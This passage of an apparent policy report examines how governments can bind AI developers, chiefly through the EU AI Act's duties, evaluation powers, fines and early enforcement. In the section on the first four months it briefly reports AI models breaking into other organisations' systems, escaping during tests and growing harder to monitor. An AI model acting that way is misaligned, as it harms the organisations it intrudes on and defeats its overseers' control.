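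The Pentagon's worry is understandable, since an army would not want a supplier to be able to change or withdraw a tool during an operation. But the government used its power against a developer that wanted limits on what its models do. It could use the same power to punish a company for refusing safety tests, or for accepting tests from an evaluator the administration disliked. Both possibilities matter to anyone who wants the United States to have more control over its developers. The designation had limited commercial effect, given that Anthropic held its record share sale less than two months after the ruling.

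### Access as a condition of the deal

An American developer that refuses an outside evaluator breaks no investment rule, because a refusal is not a transaction. But if a foreign company had bought a large stake in the developer, and the mitigation agreement required an approved evaluator to test every model before release, refusing would breach a contract with the US government. The fine could equal the value of the deal, which might be tens of billions of dollars, and CFIUS could reopen its review. No other arrangement so far carries a penalty close to that size. However, the US government would have to ask for the condition and then enforce it, and it currently wants fewer such agreements.

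A foreign government could act without Washington if the developer had accepted evaluation as a condition of building a data centre there. It could fine the local subsidiary or refuse permission to expand, although the developer could still release the model from its American servers. The government's leverage may grow over time, because a developer cannot move a finished building or its power supply to another country. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain". Developers know this and would probably demand guarantees against new conditions before building.

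## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest existing example of direct binding, because the member states have given the EU the power to make such rules. Its rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models to the EU's 450 million people took effect without a vote in any national parliament. They apply to every such company, whereas safety conditions that a government attaches to a data centre bind only the developer that wants to build there.

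### How EU law reaches companies

In September 1960 Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany into the Netherlands, and Dutch customs charged a duty of 8%. The rate had been 3% in 1958, when the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, came into force and forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. The Dutch government argued that a company could not invoke a promise between states. In 1963 the Court of Justice ruled that Van Gend en Loos could rely on the treaty in a Dutch court, because the Community was "a new legal order of international law" that gave rights to people and companies as well as states.

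Lawyers call this direct effect. The related idea of direct applicability means that a rule becomes law in every member state without any national act. The EU treaties make regulations directly applicable, and the AI Act is a regulation. So is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how officials investigate AI developers. It ends with the standard formula "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

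The AI Act mostly gives companies duties, unlike *Van Gend en Loos*, which gave a company a right. EU law has long imposed duties on companies too, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has fined them for price-fixing since 1969. The Commission still needs national authorities to collect a fine from a company that won't pay, but they may check only that its decision is genuine. The government of an EU country therefore cannot legally shield a local company from the Commission the way Washington could shield one from a UN body.

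Some people would not call the EU an international institution, because it has an elected parliament, passes most laws by majority vote and has a court that can set national laws aside. That court treated EU law as separate from international law when it annulled the freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets. But states created the EU by treaty and can leave it, as Britain did in 2020. Both views seem fair, and which one fits better depends on the company. For Mistral, the EU is a body above the French state with powers that France agreed to, while for OpenAI it is more like a large foreign government, because the United States never agreed to those powers.

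### What the Act requires of developers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Since August 2025, any company that puts a new one on the EU market has had four main duties:

- It must keep technical documentation.
- It must give information about the model to companies that build products on it.
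- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the data it used for training.

Models with "systemic risk" are those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would need roughly a month to do that many. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the group, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The power to add models matters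 because developers are learning to train capable models with less computation. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it used only about a third of the threshold to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

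The Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but does not clearly require them to involve outsiders. Signatories of the code must also have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release. They are excused if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These terms give developers much less discretion than the Paris Call's "where appropriate".

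### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. It likes to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as "a first tool of choice". If talking isn't enough, the Commission's online edition of the Act sets out what officials can do next:

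1. Under *Article 91*, they can request documents and any other information they need to judge whether the developer is complying.
2. Under *Article 92*, they can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if that information is insufficient or they want to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under *Article 93*, they can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.
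4. Under *Article 101*, they can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation.

Under the 2026 implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the past year. This protects their independence, but it could count against some of the people with the most experience testing frontier models.

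In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and a finding that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

The largest possible fine is

max (3% × worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage applies to any company with a higher turnover. OpenAI earned about $13 billion in 2025, which gives a maximum of about $390 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned more than $400 billion, so its maximum would be over $12 billion if the calculation covered the whole group. An actual fine would probably be much lower, since it must be proportionate and the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account. The developer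 gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The first four months

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that officials had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models and how they monitor use after release. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

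In September, after more news about OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that had got into the systems of three other organisations that summer. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office did not think these were enough, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.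 They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not announced a fine or a recall of any model under the Act.

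These cases may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers such escapes, and several lawyers doubt that it does. But the Act also requires developers to address systemic risks that come from the "development" of a model. The Commission's position looks stronger if the escaped models were already on sale in Europe than if they existed only inside the laboratory. If the lawyers' doubts are correct, the Act can do little about accidents like the most serious one so far.

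### Who can complain

Three routes for complaints opened around the time the new powers began. A company that has built a product on another developer's model can complain that the developer broke its duties. The company must give its name, and PPC Land, a trade publication, points out that the developer may get to read the file. Few companies will want to file such a complaint against a supplier they depend on. People who work with a developer can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Members of the public can use a general complaints form, but it covers only certain AI systems, not the duties of model developers.

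The EU also amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While legislators were still negotiating, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

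The amendment strengthened the AI Office in one respect, by giving it sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The office can carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $1.8 million a day.

### Reaching a company in California

The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, according to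 artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law.

A representative gives officials a contact but few assets to seize. American courts generally refuse to collect other governments' fines, so the Commission would have to collect from a company's assets in Europe. That should be easy with Google, which has data centres and thousands of employees there. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in Dublin and many European customers, which they could put at risk by refusing to pay.

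Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Since 2022, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that European law applies to it and does not appear to have paid.

### Lessons from data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies directly to companies, took effect on 25 May 2018. The same day, the campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator led the case because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. The regulator first proposed fining Facebook at most €36 million. Regulators from other countries overruled it, and in January 2023 it fined Meta €390 million over the two services. The case had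 taken more than four and a half years, and Meta appealed.

The AI Act avoids one cause of this delay by having the Commission oversee general-purpose models, instead of the regulator where a company has its European headquarters. Ireland therefore can't hold up a case against OpenAI. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so unlike an Irish data protection official, it has to consider trade relations.

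Blocking a product has worked faster than fining its maker. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. Within about a month, OpenAI had added an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training, and the service returned. This was only one product in one country, but OpenAI evidently preferred changing ChatGPT to losing its Italian users.

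### Products, politics and staff

Developers can also use market access as leverage by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld image-interpreting models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and OpenAI released its video generator Sora there more than two months after its American launch. Most such delays have been short, but a developer could permanently withhold a model that would fail the EU's tests, and someone elsewhere could still use that model to attack a European hospital.

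American pressure is harder for the EU to ignore. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. In December 2025 his administration had already barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the EU's technology laws, from entering the United States. The Commission usually replies that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, EU officials hope that Trump's losses in the November elections will make a global agreement on AI more likely.

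The AI Office is also small, with 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. According to Lawfare, the Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain and others wrote in an open letter in November that the Act's strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves; a larger staff could check more of these declarations.

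### Could other regions do the same?

A few regional bodies already make law that binds companies directly. OHADA, an organisation of 17 mostly French-speaking African states, adopts business laws that override national ones and has a common court in Abidjan. The Andean Community in South America copied much of the EU's legal system. Either could in principle write rules for AI developers. But the OHADA countries' combined economy is less than half the size of the Netherlands', so a developer that disliked their rules could simply leave.

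The African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, represent far more people than the EU, but their members have not given them comparable powers. To copy the EU, their governments would have to accept being bound by laws they had voted against. An EU regulation of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population, and a majority in the European Parliament. The governments would also have to let foreign officials investigate and fine their companies, and let judges from other countries make the final rulings.

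Southern Africa shows how governments may react when they feel that loss. In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled that Zimbabwe had unlawfully seized land from white farmers. Zimbabwe refused to comply. The region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and later decided that individuals should no longer be allowed to bring cases.

European integration began with a narrower transfer of power. In 1951 six countries set up the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority could tax and fine coal and steel producers directly. States could conceivably create a similar authority for AI alone. But several of the six had large coal or steel industries, so they gained shared power over one another's companies in return for ceding power over their own. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they have nothing similar to offer in return for power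 over OpenAI.

### An evaluator sent by Brussels

Suppose the American developer wants to sell its new model in Europe and turns away a private evaluator. The AI Act gives that evaluator no right to test the model, so the refusal alone does not breach the Act. If the developer has signed the code and no other qualified outsider tests the model, it has broken the code unless one of the exceptions applies. It would then struggle to show that it had met its duties under the Act. The evaluator could use the formal complaint channel for model developers' duties only if it also built products on the model. It could also take its concerns to the Commission's scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an official evaluation.

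The developer would face much more serious consequences if the Commission had appointed the evaluator. Refusing would itself be an offence, with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and officials could move to take the model off the European market. They would not need the US government's consent for either action.

But the AI Office might not act before the release. It has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and it is unclear how far the law applies to a model that is not yet on the market. The developer could also release the model everywhere except Europe and give up its European sales. If it published the weights, Europeans could still get the model.
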